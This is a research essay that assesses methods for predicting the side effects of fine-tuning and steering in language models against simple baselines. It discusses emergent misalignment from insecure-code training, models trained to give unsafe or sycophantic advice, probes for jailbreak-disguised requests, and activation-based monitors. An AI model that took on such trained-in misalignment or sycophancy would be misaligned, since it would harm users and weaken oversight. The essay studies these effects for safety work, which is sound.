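The closest substitute so far is *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026). In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from data that has no obvious connection to that preference. The researchers gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved emerald, for example, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, on those numbers and measured how much more likely it had become to name each of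 30 colours as its favourite. They repeated this with every colour as the teacher's favourite to fill a complete matrix, and did the same for cities, animals and trees.

Zhao and Zhong based their best forecast on activations. They recorded how the system prompt changed the teacher's activations just before it wrote any numbers, then added 30% of that change to the untrained student's activations while it answered the questions about favourites. The forecast for each colour was the resulting rise in its log probability. They subtracted the donor and recipient averages from both the forecasts and the measured changes before comparing them. Across twelve experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.81.

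Those figures include each donor's effect on itself, which isn't a side effect. Leaving it out lowered the correlation in one colour experiment from 0.80 to 0.74. A forecast that compared the teachers' probabilities for different numbers, without using activations, reached 0.50. At least in this setting, then, activations can predict pair-specific effects of fine-tuning. Neither the recipient mean nor differences in donor strength can explain the result.

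However, the setting is unusually favourable to predictions from internals because the student learns to imitate a prompted copy of itself. The change that the prompt makes to the teacher's activations may therefore be very close to what the student learns. Ordinary training data has no such teacher. Zhao and Zhong also didn't score some obvious simple baselines. One would predict more spillover between colours of similar hue, and another would ask the prompted teacher for its favourite colour.

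Their results over time suggest another reason why drift did so well in fine-tuning. After 43 weight updates, students of different teachers had changed in almost the same way. Blue, the model's strong favourite at first, had become less likely under 29 of the 30 teachers. The matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in it, was 1.09. By update 471, the effective rank had risen to 4.74, and the correlation between the activation forecast and the pair-specific effects from 0.15 to 0.74.

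Hunter and colleagues trained their Qwen models on 50 examples in batches of eight, which is only six or seven updates. A model probably picks up a trait faster from answers that openly display it than from sequences of numbers, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Still, drift may account for less of the spillover after longer training, which would leave more for a forecast from activations to predict.

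## Predictions from the training data, compared with simple rivals

A developer deciding whether to train on a dataset can predict side effects from its examples as well as from the name of the trait it targets. They can run the examples through the model, convert them to text embeddings, or have another language model read them. Several studies from 2026 used one of these methods. Most left out at least one obvious rival, but we can sometimes add the comparison from their published figures.

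### Activations and text embeddings

*Where do LLM values come from* predicts how fine-tuning changes the weight a model gives to 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. To measure these weights, the researchers asked the model 43,960 questions, each involving an implicit choice between two values. A judge rated every answer from 0 to 6 on both values, and a statistical model converted these comparisons into one score per value, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. The forecasting task was to rank the values by how much their scores would change.

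The study compares three versions of dataset projection, based on activations, gradients and text embeddings. The embeddings come from a commercial model that converts a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. They are a naive rival because they contain nothing about the internals of the model being trained, but unlike the recipient mean, they use the donor.

For most training runs, all three methods did better than chance. Activations gave the most consistent positive correlations and did best on preference training, but text embeddings did better on supervised fine-tuning. That is disappointing for the activation method, since most research on side effects uses supervised fine-tuning. But it is easy to understand, because a dataset of warm, supportive answers will probably make a model warmer, and a forecaster can tell that the answers are warm without looking inside the model.

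Activations did have an advantage on a dataset of buggy code. Training a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on it lowered some safety-related values. The text embeddings couldn't predict this because the data looked like ordinary programming, while predictions from the activations correlated moderately with the actual changes. Cases like this are the main reason to look inside a model. But this is one dataset among more than ten training runs, enough that one method could beat another on one of them by luck.

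The forecasts failed on three of the runs. One used the harmlessness dataset whose preferred answers were less safe than the model's own. The other two were the most realistic supervised training in the study, the stages Olmo's developers had used to turn the base model into an assistant. A base model's own answers may be a poor starting point for a projection, and long training may overwrite so much that the starting point hardly matters.

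The method only ranks changes, so its forecasts did not show that three Llama models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice would become openly misaligned.

### The refusal confounder

Many of the 265 values partly measure a model's tendency to refuse. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for example, by declining to help someone copy a book. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, which is the share of refusals among the answers that most favoured it. For frontier models, this score often correlated strongly with how the model ranked its values. The correlation was positive for Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

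This suggests a very simple rival. The forecaster guesses whether a dataset will make the model refuse more or less, and predicts that every value will shift in proportion to its refusal score:

S(A→B) ≈ s_A × q_B

Here q_B is the refusal score of value B, measured from the average, and s_A is how much dataset A increases refusing. The researchers report the absolute correlation between the actual changes and the refusal scores, which is the score this rival would get if it always guessed the direction correctly. The activation forecasts sometimes beat it, so they captured more than refusal in those cases. In the other cases, refusal could explain all of their success. Using only the few strongest components of the value directions sometimes improved the forecasts slightly, which also suggests that a simple common factor accounts for much of their success.

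The recipient mean could do badly here even if refusal explained everything. Suppose respect for intellectual property has a q of +0.5 and luxury has −0.5. One dataset raises refusing by 1 and another lowers it by 1:

| Dataset | Intellectual property | Luxury |
|---|---|---|
| More refusing | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Less refusing | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

One fact about each dataset predicts every cell, even though the averages are useless. So beating the recipient mean in such a matrix would be weak evidence that a method had found anything subtle. The steering study had a similar problem because its donors ranged from terse to elaborate.

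The refusal scores alone don't show the direction of the change, as the researchers point out. A language model could probably find the direction by comparing the training answers with the model's current answers and judging which show more refusal. The researchers didn't score this rival. They also didn't score the recipient mean, although they had measured the same values after many training runs.

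They tried to remove the confounder by writing a second set of questions that rarely lead to refusals. Changes in the values still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. Refusing therefore seems to be one sign of a broader difference between cautious and permissive models, which remains even when refusals are removed from the test. A partial correlation that controlled for the refusal scores would show how much the activations add.

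### Checking predicted rates against no change

Wang and colleagues, who add a dataset's average activation to an untrained model and watch what it does, predict rates rather than rankings. This makes it possible to compare their forecasts with a guess that nothing will change. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each of four favourites, in percent:

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After biased data | After normal data |
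|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 13.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 9.4 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 5.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. The one for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the one for New York City had the wrong direction. The method also underestimated a large effect on another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It predicted that 23.2% of answers would name the panda, but 63.4% did after training.

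Wang and colleagues compare their method with a keyword search, GPT-4o's reading of the data and injecting random vectors. The keyword search and GPT-4o scored zero on every dataset, which was almost inevitable because people and language models had already screened the data. GPT-4o's failure is still informative, since its prompt explained that data can carry hidden preferences and listed what to look for. But GPT-4o was rating how strongly each example hinted at Reagan, not how often the trained model would name him. If its zero is treated as a forecast of 0%, it is a worse rival than a guess of no change, which would have been 9.4%.

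The paper doesn't score the guess of no change, but its table has the figures needed to do so. Over the four biased datasets, the average error is 46.0 percentage points for no change and 40.5 for the method, which gives the method a skill score of 0.12. The shift after neutral training, listed in the last column, can serve as another rival. Its average error is 28.5 points, because training on normal data also removed the model's preference for New York City. The method's skill score against this rival is −0.42.

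The outcome of both comparisons depends on New York City. Without it, the method's average error is 27.5 points, compared with 37.1 for both rivals. The neutral shift also requires a training run, which the method is meant to avoid. Still, a developer wouldn't have known in advance to ignore the forecast for New York City.

The safety results are closer. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts. These are the rates after training on four datasets:

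| Training data | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that include safety topics | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Instructions without safety topics | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 44.85 | 45.40 |

The method correctly predicted a rise in all four cases, but its average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. It ranked the two instruction datasets correctly against each other, and did the same for the two code datasets. But it rated both instruction datasets as more dangerous than both code datasets, when the opposite was true. A developer who chose the dataset with the lowest forecast would have picked insecure code, although the instructions with safety topics were the safest choice. Even these modest results may overstate the method's accuracy, because of how the researchers chose the strength of the injection.

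### Having a language model read the data

Chen and colleagues use no activations. Their benchmark tests 16 failure modes with 200 multiple-choice questions each. Exactly one answer to each question is misaligned, and the model answers every question 20 times.

Their forecaster works in three steps. First GPT-5 inspects the 1,000 training examples with search and sampling tools, typically reading 100 to 200 of them. It writes a report of up to 200 words on the problems it finds and how common they are. Then Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and some of the examples, and scores how coherently the data pushes a model towards each failure mode. Finally a logistic regression combines four numbers:

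log odds = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b

Here α is the failure mode's base rate in earlier training runs, b is how often the target model already shows the failure, γ is the coherence score for this failure mode, and B is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. All four are measured in standard deviations from their averages. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. The forecast rises to 27% if the failure mode is one standard deviation more common than average, or to 48% if instead the dataset is one standard deviation worse, which normally raises both B and γ.

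The failure appeared in 95 of the 426 test cases. A constant forecast of 22% would therefore have a Brier score of about 0.173, which serves as the baseline for the skill scores below:

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four numbers | 0.801 | 0.134 | 0.23 |
| α and b, without reading the data | 0.736 | 0.148 | 0.15 |
| α alone | 0.713 | 0.153 | 0.12 |
| Language model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 0.05 |
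| B, γ and b, without the base rate | 0.655 | 0.165 | 0.05 |
| Constant 22% | 0.500 | 0.173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 | −0.19 |

The full forecaster has a skill score of 0.12 against the base rate alone. The score is about 0.08 when calculated from the Brier score of 0.140 that one of the paper's tables gives for a version fitted to slightly less data.

Language models forecast poorly when they only read the data. Seventeen frontier models, each shown 100 examples and a description of the target model, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, below the base rate's 0.713. Target models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448. With the four numbers in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that a constant forecast had a better Brier score. Language models seem more useful here for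 describing the data than for estimating how often training goes wrong.

Results from other models helped the readers. When Chen and colleagues added a table showing how weaker models had changed after the same training, the AUROCs of three frontier models rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table. The four-number forecaster scored higher without using such results, and it also beat a majority vote among other models trained on the same data. But the vote is a weaker baseline than it needs to be, because it predicts no failure even when five of 12 models failed. A forecast of 42% would use the same information better, but the paper doesn't score it.

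### What reading the data adds

Dropping the base rate hurts the pooled score more than dropping both scores from reading the data, which might suggest that reading is of secondary importance. The separate scores within failure modes and within datasets show where it matters:

| Numbers used | AUROC, all cases | Within a failure mode | Within a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
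| α and b | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| α, b and B | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |

For someone who has already chosen a dataset and wants to know which failures to test for, reading it adds practically nothing to the base rates and the model's starting rates. Reading helps a lot in choosing between datasets, probably more than the rise from 0.700 to 0.800 suggests. For a given model and failure mode, α and b are the same for every dataset, so the 0.700 must come from telling models apart, and the forecaster can rank datasets for a particular model only by reading them.

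This forecaster outperformed every other method in the study, even though the information it gets from reading the dataset is fairly crude. B is a single rating of the whole dataset, the same for every failure mode. γ is the only number specific to a pair, and leaving it out made the forecasts very slightly better. In terms of the spillover matrix, the forecaster adds a donor effect to a recipient effect and has almost no information about pair-specific effects.

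A forecast from activations would have to beat B to be worth the extra work. Chen and colleagues didn't test such a forecast because, they say, Wang and colleagues' method can't run on proprietary models. But GPT-4.1 is the only one of the five models in the test set with closed weights, so the comparison would be possible on the other four.

The standard error of about 0.03 understates the uncertainty in the AUROC of 0.801, because it treats the 426 cases as independent when they come from only 27 training runs on nine datasets. When the researchers repeated the test with 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

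They also used the forecasts to clean a sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations, removing 244 that seemed likely to cause trouble. The natural rival is to delete 244 at random. This table shows how much misalignment training then added, in percentage points averaged over failure modes:

| Model | No deletion | Forecast-guided deletion | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
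| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than the method, and it did so again when the researchers selected the conversations a second time. Comparing the method only with no deletion would have made it look successful on all three models.

### Why the dataset matters so much in this benchmark

In the steering study, the recipient explained far more of the variation in effect size than the donor did. Chen and colleagues found the reverse. The dataset explained 33% of the variance in whether a failure appeared, and the target model explained 19%. The failure mode explained another 8%, and the remaining 40% was a mixture of interactions and noise.

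Part of the difference comes from how the figures were calculated. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate average for every combination of dataset and failure mode, so their 33% includes pair-specific effects as well as donor effects. Fitting so many averages to 2,336 cases also inflates the figure somewhat.

The choice of datasets probably matters more. Of the 20 in the calculation, seven were harmless, seven consisted entirely of bad answers, and six mixed bad answers into ordinary data. The definition of a failure was also designed to exclude nearly all changes from harmless training. To see how much this could explain, suppose half the datasets are harmless and never produce a failure, and the other half produce each failure 50% of the time. Failures then appear in 25% of cases, about the rate in the training data. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the variance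 between datasets is 0.25² = 0.0625, a third of the total.

In this example, the harmful datasets don't differ from one another. Without the harmless half, the choice of dataset would explain nothing, and a rating like B would be useless. The donors in the steering study were more alike than this mix of harmful and harmless datasets, because each was a deliberate attempt to produce a behaviour. The strength of the recipient mean as a rival therefore depends on which donors researchers choose. A developer should prefer results from a mix of datasets like those under consideration, where harmful datasets will rarely make up half.

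### Training a model to predict its own side effects

The strength of a recipient-only baseline also depends on the model. In a preliminary project described on an online forum, researchers fine-tuned models on bad advice in one area, such as careers, and tested them in others, such as finance. They then trained the original model to predict the fine-tuned model's answers from a prompt containing a few examples of the bad advice and a question from another area. A judge rated how evil the predicted and actual answers were, from 0 to 100.

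The project used 100 areas of advice and held out half of them. A recipient-only baseline shuffled the real results for each test area among the training areas, so it kept information about the test area (the recipient) but lost information about the training area (the donor). A donor-only baseline did the reverse. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, both baselines had smaller errors than the trained predictor. On correlation, the predictor beat the donor-only baseline but lost to the recipient-only one. With a model of 4 billion parameters, it beat both.

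The researchers' explanation is that the small model's answers depended almost entirely on the test area, whatever its training had been about, so a predictor could gain little from information about the donor. The win at 4 billion parameters is evidence that a model can learn something about donors, but the rival could have been stronger. Shuffling results instead of averaging them adds noise, which makes a baseline easier to beat. The project also predicted how evil the answers were after training rather than how much they had changed, so existing differences between test areas helped the recipient-only baseline.

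The researchers doubted that these cases were hard enough, since someone who has seen bad advice in a few areas lead to bad advice elsewhere can guess what happens in the other cases. They looked for side effects that people couldn't predict, but failed to reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Predicting from results after training

Some accurate predictions rely on measurements from the trained model. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to be unsafe or sycophantic in one area and measured the same trait in others. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data, the length of training and other settings. For each pair of areas, the results lay close to one line:

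Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = a + c × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training area)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. With invented values of a = −0.5 and c = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 31% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time, the DIY rate would be 70%.

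To test the line as a forecast, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth. The median held-out R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, and the typical error for both traits was about 10 percentage points. R² compares the predictions with the average of the fifth model's own results, an unusually demanding baseline because a real forecaster wouldn't have those results. In seven of the 50 tests for unsafe advice, the score was negative, meaning the line predicted worse than that average. The lowest score, −6.81, came from Olmo 3, whose rate of unsafe cooking advice hardly varied, so its average was very hard to beat.

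The paper doesn't score the simplest rival, predicting the same rate in other areas as in the training area. For sycophancy, this might work almost as well as the paper's method. When the researchers trained only three layers of a model at a time, its sycophancy in other areas was about the same as in the training area.

These scores can't be compared with those for a spillover matrix, because the trait stays the same while the topic changes, and much of the variation comes from how strongly each run trained the model. The forecast also needs the trained model's behaviour in the training area, so it can't help anyone choose a dataset beforehand. It could save some testing afterwards, and it shows how much a side effect can depend on the strength of training. Dataset projection doesn't account for the learning rate, the number of updates or which layers the developer trains. The choice of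 layers changed the line for unsafe advice. In one comparison, its slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before fine-tuning, but took them from the test questions instead of the training data. They measured the original model's activations on each question along 150 random directions, then used a regression to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. Their slides report R² values of 0.22 to 0.52 and errors 3 to 7.5 points smaller than those of a baseline that predicts the mean score for every question. Even with an R² of 0.52, the typical error is still 69% of that baseline's.

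The regression learns from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it too requires training the model first. Its results show that some questions bring out misalignment more than others and that activations can partly identify them. This information about recipients might help with new test questions that have no recipient mean yet.

The mean score is a weak rival for this purpose. The pre-trained model's score on each question had an average correlation of about 0.30 with the fine-tuned model's score, which corresponds to about 9% of the variance. The activations seem to predict better than that, but the researchers didn't test how much the activations add to the pre-trained model's score. The researchers also had scores for the same questions after training on several different datasets. They could have averaged each question's scores over the other datasets to get its recipient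 mean, and used text embeddings of the questions to check whether the prediction needed the model's activations.

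## Arguments for and against requiring a baseline

Most studies of side effects leave out at least one obvious rival, and how much this matters depends on what the predictions are for. The argument for requiring a baseline has three premises:

1. People predict side effects in order to decide what to train on and what to test afterwards.
2. A prediction improves a decision only if it adds to what the decision-maker already knows.
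3. Developers often know the recipient means and base rates already, or can find them out cheaply.

If all of these are true, anyone who presents a new predictor should report how much it adds to the averages.

The claim that a prediction must add something to a baseline comes from ordinary decision theory. Suppose a reliable test for deception takes one day, and releasing a deceptive model would require four days of repairs. Testing is worthwhile whenever the chance of deception is above 25%. If deception appeared after 40% of earlier training runs, the developer should test. A forecast that raises the estimate to 60% has no value, however accurate it is, because the developer was going to test anyway. A forecast that lowers the estimate to 10% lets the developer skip the test, which replaces one day of testing with an expected 0.4 days of repairs.

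### Reporting, beating or adding

A rule about baselines could have three levels of strictness. It could require researchers to report the baseline's score next to their predictor's, to beat the baseline's score, or to show that their predictor and the baseline together do better than the baseline alone.

A rule that predictors must beat the baseline can reject a predictor that improves the ranking when combined with that baseline. Without base rates, Chen and colleagues' forecaster ranked the cases less well than the base rates did, so the rule would reject it. But the two together ranked the cases better than either did alone.

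Requiring a predictor to beat the baseline makes sense when a developer has to choose one or the other. Developers seldom face that choice with a recipient mean, because once someone has measured it, they can keep using it with no extra work. A better test of a predictor's usefulness is therefore whether combining it with the baseline improves on the baseline alone by enough to change some decisions.

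A rule that only requires researchers to report the baseline's score is hard to object to because it sets no standard of success. Researchers could still publish a predictor that does worse than the recipient mean, and readers could decide whether that matters for their purposes.

### Precedents in interpretability

Researchers who study models' internals have already had this argument about sparse autoencoders. Early evaluations mostly checked how well an autoencoder rebuilt the activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether the features would help someone who already had ordinary methods. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations with five standard methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it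 on separate test data. They then added autoencoder-based probes to the options and repeated the process.

The new probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. A practitioner with more options can pick a worse one by chance, so this design can show whether a method hurts or helps. The researchers also found no average improvement on small or unbalanced datasets, where they had expected interpretable features to be most useful.

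They also found that a weak baseline can make a method look much better than it is. An earlier evaluation by other researchers had favoured autoencoder probes that combine information from every token of a prompt. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, such probes won on 19.6% of datasets against baselines that read only the last token, but on 8.7% against baselines that could also use every token.

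Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on requests disguised by jailbreaks absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of data but distinctly worse on new ones, although the team had hoped that using a few interpretable features would make a probe less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Partly because of these results, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

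Smith and colleagues would have counted it as a good sign if autoencoders had beaten the baseline, or had come close to it while working in a substantially different way. This standard is sensible because combining the baseline with a method that makes different mistakes may work better than the baseline alone.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Some methods had to detect a concept in a text, and others had to make the model include one in its answers. A judge gave these answers a single score from 0 to 2 that combined the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The table gives averages for some of the methods. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

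| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference of averages, the usual way to build a trait direction, had the highest detection score, but a method that only counted words came within 0.03 of it. Counting may have done so well partly because a language model wrote the test texts and tends to use telltale words. Even so, a high detection score is weak evidence that a trait direction captures anything a reader couldn't find in the text.

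In a reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the autoencoders had done badly because their features were poorly labelled. They relabelled the features by matching them with the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches. For several forums, the relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though still not as well as prompting.

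This result probably overstates the improvement. LoRA's score comes from the original list of concepts, while the autoencoders' new scores come from the forum tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, so the tags seem easier, and LoRA might have improved on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow prompts. That may be a good point about scientific merit, but somebody who wants a poem about baseball can get one by prompting.

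These precedents show that researchers can spend years on a method before anyone compares it with a simple one, and that the first comparisons are often too easy. They don't show that a model's internals are useless for prediction, since the linear probes that beat the autoencoders also use activations.

### Finding patterns where there are none

Another check is to run a method on a system that can't contain what the method is looking for. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent tests on noise give at least one positive result 64% of the time.

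*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI. In one demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model whose weights were random. A probe trained on the activations still predicted better than chance whether a sentence was favourable. The researchers recommend repeating an analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only the difference between the original and the copy as a finding. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the other effects substantially smaller.

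The same control would be easy to apply to side effects. Researchers could compute trait directions in a copy of the model with random weights, then check whether the cosines between them predict the real model's spillovers. These cosines might be predictive because descriptions of similar traits use similar words, and even a random network tends to give similar activations for similar text. If so, the forecast would work because of how the prompts are worded.

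The recipient mean would still be needed as a baseline if a forecast passed this test, because the forecast might depend on what the model has learned and yet reflect only which traits change easily.

### When nobody has measured the averages

A recipient mean can take a lot of computation to measure, and at a cold start it doesn't exist. A developer who wants a forecast in order to avoid those measurements can't use a baseline that requires them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* needed roughly 128,000 steered answers per model for its matrix. Based on the study's figures for each set of prompts, generating and grading the answers for all six sets would take about 180 to 210 hours on a graphics processor.

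This is a good reason not to require a cold-start method to beat the recipient mean, but it doesn't justify leaving the mean out of a paper. Researchers have to measure side effects to score their forecasts, and they can calculate the mean from the same measurements.

A rough average also requires far fewer answers than the whole matrix. In that study, steering one behaviour took 1,920 answers, about as many as building the forecaster. An average over three donors would take 5,760, less than 5% of the total for the matrix. It would be noisy, but a developer who is willing to collect data for a forecaster could reasonably collect a few times as much for direct measurements.

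Finally, some baselines don't require any measured side effects. In the steering study, forecasts based on the similarity between written descriptions of behaviours had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.10 for new donors, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for propagation. Propagation, which forecasts from activations, therefore clearly beat a baseline that a cold-start user could have. For fine-tuning, however, a forecast from activations should be tested against a stronger baseline before anyone recommends it for cold starts. That baseline is the system prompt that asks for the donor trait, which did about as well as drift in the study by Hunter and colleagues.

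### Choosing among ten datasets

A recipient mean can be well known and still be useless for a particular decision. Suppose a developer has ten candidate datasets and wants the one that will raise sycophancy least. In earlier training runs, sycophancy rose by 0.55 on average, so the recipient mean predicts 0.55 for every dataset. A forecast from activations gives a different figure for each. With invented numbers, the results might be:

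| Dataset | Recipient mean | Forecast from activations | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The forecast's squared errors add up to 5.13, about six times the recipient mean's 0.825. If forecasts had to beat the recipient mean on squared error, this one would fail. But its rank correlation with the actual rises is 0.61, and a developer who trusts it will choose dataset 1, where sycophancy rises by 0.2. A developer with only the recipient mean must choose at random and can expect a rise of 0.55.

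The example is consistent with the principle that a prediction must add to what people already know. This developer can't use the recipient mean to choose between datasets, so any real ability to rank them adds something. But the developer could also rank them by having a language model read them or by comparing text embeddings, and the forecast should have to beat those methods. Comparing it only with the recipient mean would be too harsh under squared error and too lenient under correlation within a recipient.

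A similar choice comes up in steering, where a developer may want to know which direction will disturb other behaviours least. The steering study predicted the total disturbance from the length of Wv, which is the steering direction v after the fitted map W carries it forward a few layers. The rank correlations with the measured totals were 0.51 on Gemma-3-4B, 0.79 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B.

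The strongest usable steering strength is a simple baseline here too. It indicates how disruptive a direction is, because the researchers steered less strongly with directions that soon made the text degenerate. It had correlations of −0.65, −0.62 and −0.68 with the total disturbance, about as strong as the forecast's. After controlling for it, the forecast's correlations were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56. The result for Gemma-3-4B narrowly missed statistical significance, but on the other two models the forecast clearly added information beyond the baseline. Unlike the baseline, the forecast also has the practical advantage of requiring no steering.

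### Explanation and control

Some researchers predict side effects to test their understanding of training rather than to guide a training decision. *Where do LLM values come from* describes prediction as a proxy task, an idea it credits to Neel Nanda and colleagues. Researchers can't directly measure how well they understand why certain data teaches a model certain values, so they measure how well they can predict those values from the data. Good predictions would imply good understanding.

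If the aim is to understand what the data teaches, a baseline matters even more. A recipient mean predicts many side effects fairly well without any information about the data, so its success isn't evidence of understanding, and neither is a forecast from activations that does no better. Good predictions are evidence of understanding only to the extent that people couldn't have made them without it. The researchers seem to accept this. They compared their method with text embeddings, want future work to include language-model judges as baselines, and call their own results "somewhat inconclusive".

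An explanation can also be correct without predicting well. Some theories of exchange rates, for example, imply that rates follow something close to a random walk. Researchers can test such an explanation by intervening, as OpenAI's researchers did when they steered GPT-4o along its toxic persona direction and produced misaligned answers. These experiments need their own baselines. Steering with a random direction of the same length would show whether any disturbance has the same effect, and trying a prompt or additional training would show whether the behaviour can be controlled more easily.

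Methods that are good for prediction can be poor for control. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering. The reverse may also hold, so a direction that fails to predict side effects might still help to prevent them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore asks researchers to declare which questions an explanation should answer and to test it on those. This seems better than exempting explanations from comparison.

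Some interpretability teams now have openly practical aims. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team was shifting from seeking complete explanations of neural networks to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. The company already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The practical argument for a baseline applies fully to tools like these, and the obvious baseline is a monitor that reads only the model's outputs.

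### Rare but severe side effects

Average accuracy may be the wrong measure of a forecast. Developers can tolerate many small errors about politeness if a forecast correctly predicts that a model will start recommending violence. A recipient mean is poorly suited to predicting such a change, because it relies on the next training run resembling earlier ones. Before anyone had fine-tuned a model on insecure code, no average of past results would have predicted emergent misalignment.

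The choice of error measure can decide whether a forecast beats the baseline. Suppose five of 1,000 side effects are severe. The baseline misses each of those five by 3 standard deviations and every other effect by 0.3. A forecast gets the five severe effects exactly right but misses the others by 0.35. The baseline has the smaller average error, 0.31 against 0.35, but the forecast has the smaller average squared error, 0.122 against 0.135, because squaring gives more weight to large misses.

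This is a strong argument against relying on a single average, but researchers still need a baseline. A side effect is surprising only relative to what people expected, so researchers have to work out a reasonable expectation before they can identify the surprises. They could then use each method to flag a fixed number of effects for testing and count how many of the severe ones it finds. A few cases can be enough for this. If a method flags 10% of all effects in advance and those include three of the five severe ones, the chance of doing that well by luck is less than 1%.

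Existing forecasts don't do especially well on this kind of test. In the steering study, the tenth of effects that propagation predicted to be largest contained 18% to 23% of the actual largest tenth, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. Propagation correctly predicted the direction of 90% to 97% of the large effects it found, but a developer who relied on it to find the largest effects would have missed about four in five. Some of these large effects were also predictable from the recipient alone, so not all of them count as surprises.

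### Giving new methods time

Forecasts from activations are new, and a strict rule might lead researchers to abandon them too early. Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues warn that it is extremely hard to tell the fundamental flaws of autoencoders from the fixable ones. Jørgensen and Hansen got better results with better labels, which suggests that at least some of the early failures were fixable.

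But time doesn't always help. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Baselines also improve over time, often with very little work, so a promising method can get better and still lose ground to them. The researchers argue that baselines deserve as much effort as the new method.

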